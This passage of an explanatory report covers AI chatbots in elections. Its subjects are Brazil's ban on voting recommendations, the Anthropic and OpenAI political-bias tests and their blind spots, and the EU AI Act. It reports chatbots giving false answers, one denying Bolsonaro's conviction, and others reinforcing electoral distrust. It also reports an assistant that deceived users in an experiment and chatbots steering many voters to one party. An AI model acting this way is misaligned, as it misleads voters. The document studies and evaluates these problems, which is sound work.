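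The authorities disagreed about how well the ban was working. On 2 September, the court's disinformation unit told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked for recommendations. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) calls that assessment generous, citing a new study of eight chatbots. The prosecutors had opened an inquiry into whether AI companies were breaking the rules, as Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* reports. The unit's praise and the 90% figure could both be accurate if the unit looked only for open endorsements, but Ekō had also found open endorsements two months earlier.

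Two days before the first round on 4 October, the research institute FGV published a study in which chatbots avoided recommending a vote. But Caparroz (2026) reports in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* that when the chatbots mentioned both leading candidates, they named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of answers. Caparroz adds that this is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president and led several polls, and either fact could explain the order. A strict judge might still call it prioritising, which a company could avoid by shuffling the names.

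The ban does nothing about false or misleading answers that make no voting recommendation. In Ekō's test, Meta AI denied that Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted and jailed. A study by the research centre InternetLab found that AI tools were reinforcing distrust of the electoral system (Mori, 2026, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*). The court's own assistant, ChatVote, covers only practical matters such as polling places and the electoral calendar. On 23 October, Senado Notícias reported that regional courts could add it to their websites (*TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores*, 2026).

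### How developers test for even-handedness

Anthropic's test, described in November 2025 in *Measuring political bias in Claude*, uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides. If the topic were the school-roof bond, one prompt would ask for a persuasive essay in favour and the other for one against. The model answers each separately, and a second model judges whether the two answers fulfil the request equally and are equally detailed and well supported. If the essay in favour cites engineers and costs while the essay against is a short paragraph of caveats, the pair fails.

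The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and a model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic also measured how often a model refused and how often it acknowledged the other side's arguments. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although their even-handedness scores were almost equal. A model can therefore pass by writing two equally one-sided essays, though a real user usually reads only one of them.

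OpenAI's test, published in October 2025 as *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, varies the user's tone instead. It has about 500 prompts, with five for each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. For the bond, a strongly liberal user might ask why selfish homeowners want children to sit under a leaking roof, and a strongly conservative user might ask why the school board keeps robbing taxpayers. A good answer would give both users the same facts without adopting either one's language.

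In OpenAI's test, a grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and that strongly liberal prompts biased answers more than strongly conservative ones did.

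It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If politics made up 5.75% of ChatGPT's use, the share Anthropic measured for Claude in September 2026, 0.01% of all responses would equal about one in 575 political responses. Michelotti and Dourado put ChatGPT's traffic at 18 billion messages a week in 2025, so 0.01% would be up to 1.8 million biased responses a week.

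OpenAI's fifth fault brings its test into conflict with Brazil's ban. A chatbot could lose marks in the test for declining to compare two candidates' health policies, but it could break Brazilian law if it compared them and put one ahead.

Figures in Anthropic's October 2026 report on preparing for the US midterms imply that a ban only on naming a choice would affect just one in fifty or so of Claude's election conversations. Under ITS Rio's interpretation, Brazil's ban would affect many more, because it also covers comparisons that rank candidates. For those midterms, Anthropic chose instead to add state-by-state answers to voting questions and official results.

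### What a good score can hide

Both tests judge the text of an answer and reveal little about its sources. OpenAI's test excludes web search, yet the voting advice in Japan and the disguised local news sites in the United States show how much sources can matter during a campaign. A chatbot could summarise a party's website in balanced language and still mislead. In the bond example, a model that left the district's reserves out of both essays would pass Anthropic's test, because the grader compares the essays only with each other, not with the town's accounts.

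The symmetry test has the opposite problem on topics where the evidence is lopsided, because an honest answer fails it. A model that argued equally well that Brazil's voting machines are secure and that they are rigged would look even-handed while spreading a falsehood. A developer can leave such topics out of the test or tell the grader to allow for the facts, but then it has to decide which questions are settled, and people whose view is rejected may see that decision as biased.

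Neither test checks for the pattern found in Japan and the Netherlands, where chatbots recommended one party to many different voters. Checking for it would require giving a model hundreds of voter profiles and counting its recommendations. Pairs of opposing prompts also suit a country with two main parties better than Brazil, where at least ten people were seeking the presidency in May. The audits there found that chatbots rarely mentioned the least popular of them.

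### The European Union's middle course

The EU's AI Act neither forbids voting advice nor requires chatbots to be neutral. Since February 2025, it has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a penalty that Brazil's rule lacks.

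It would be hard to apply to most of the influence in these cases. A chatbot that openly recommends a party is not deceiving anyone. The assistant in the eight-week experiment did deceive its users, but its effect was so small that a regulator would struggle to show it had materially distorted anyone's decision.

The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election's outcome or how people vote. It exempts tools that only help a campaign with logistics. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will therefore not be in force for France's presidential election in April 2027.

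The word "intended" limits this category. A campaign's persuasion bot clearly falls within it, and a chatbot built to match voters with parties probably does too. A general-purpose chatbot probably does not if its maker never meant it for elections, even though many more voters use general-purpose chatbots than the other two kinds.

### The price of each remedy

Brazilians voted in October for a president, governors, senators, and federal and state legislators. A voter looking for a state legislator who cares about sewage needs help sorting a very long list of candidates, and the ban, read strictly, stops a chatbot from giving it. This help is both the most useful and the riskiest, as in the obscure American contests that people ask Claude about. A narrower rule could forbid chatbots to name a choice but let them sort candidates by a criterion the voter states, provided they list every candidate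 who meets it and give their sources.

A ban also depends on every popular service obeying it. A voter refused by one chatbot can ask another within seconds, and could also run a downloadable model on her own computer, leaving the court no company to fine. AFP found people on X publicly asking Grok which candidate to support. If only the careful companies comply, the remaining advice will come from the careless ones. It is unknown how many voters would look for it.

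Neutrality tests avoid this problem, but the developer decides what neutral means by choosing the topics, the wording and the grader. In Anthropic's test, its own model graded the main results. Those grades matched GPT-5's 92% of the time, but two models can miss the same bias. In the test's favour, Anthropic published it for others to run, and two competitors' models scored higher than Anthropic's own.

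Outside testing would improve both remedies. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argues that Brazil has the rule but lacks public tests of whether chatbots obey it. The court's ordinance requires companies to test their safeguards but keeps the detailed results confidential. Confidentiality makes some sense, because publishing weaknesses would help people exploit them, but it leaves voters relying on the authority that found the chatbots' behaviour extremely responsible. ITS Rio now collects chatbots' answers about the presidency and all 27 governorships daily, and researchers, journalists and public bodies can ask to see them.
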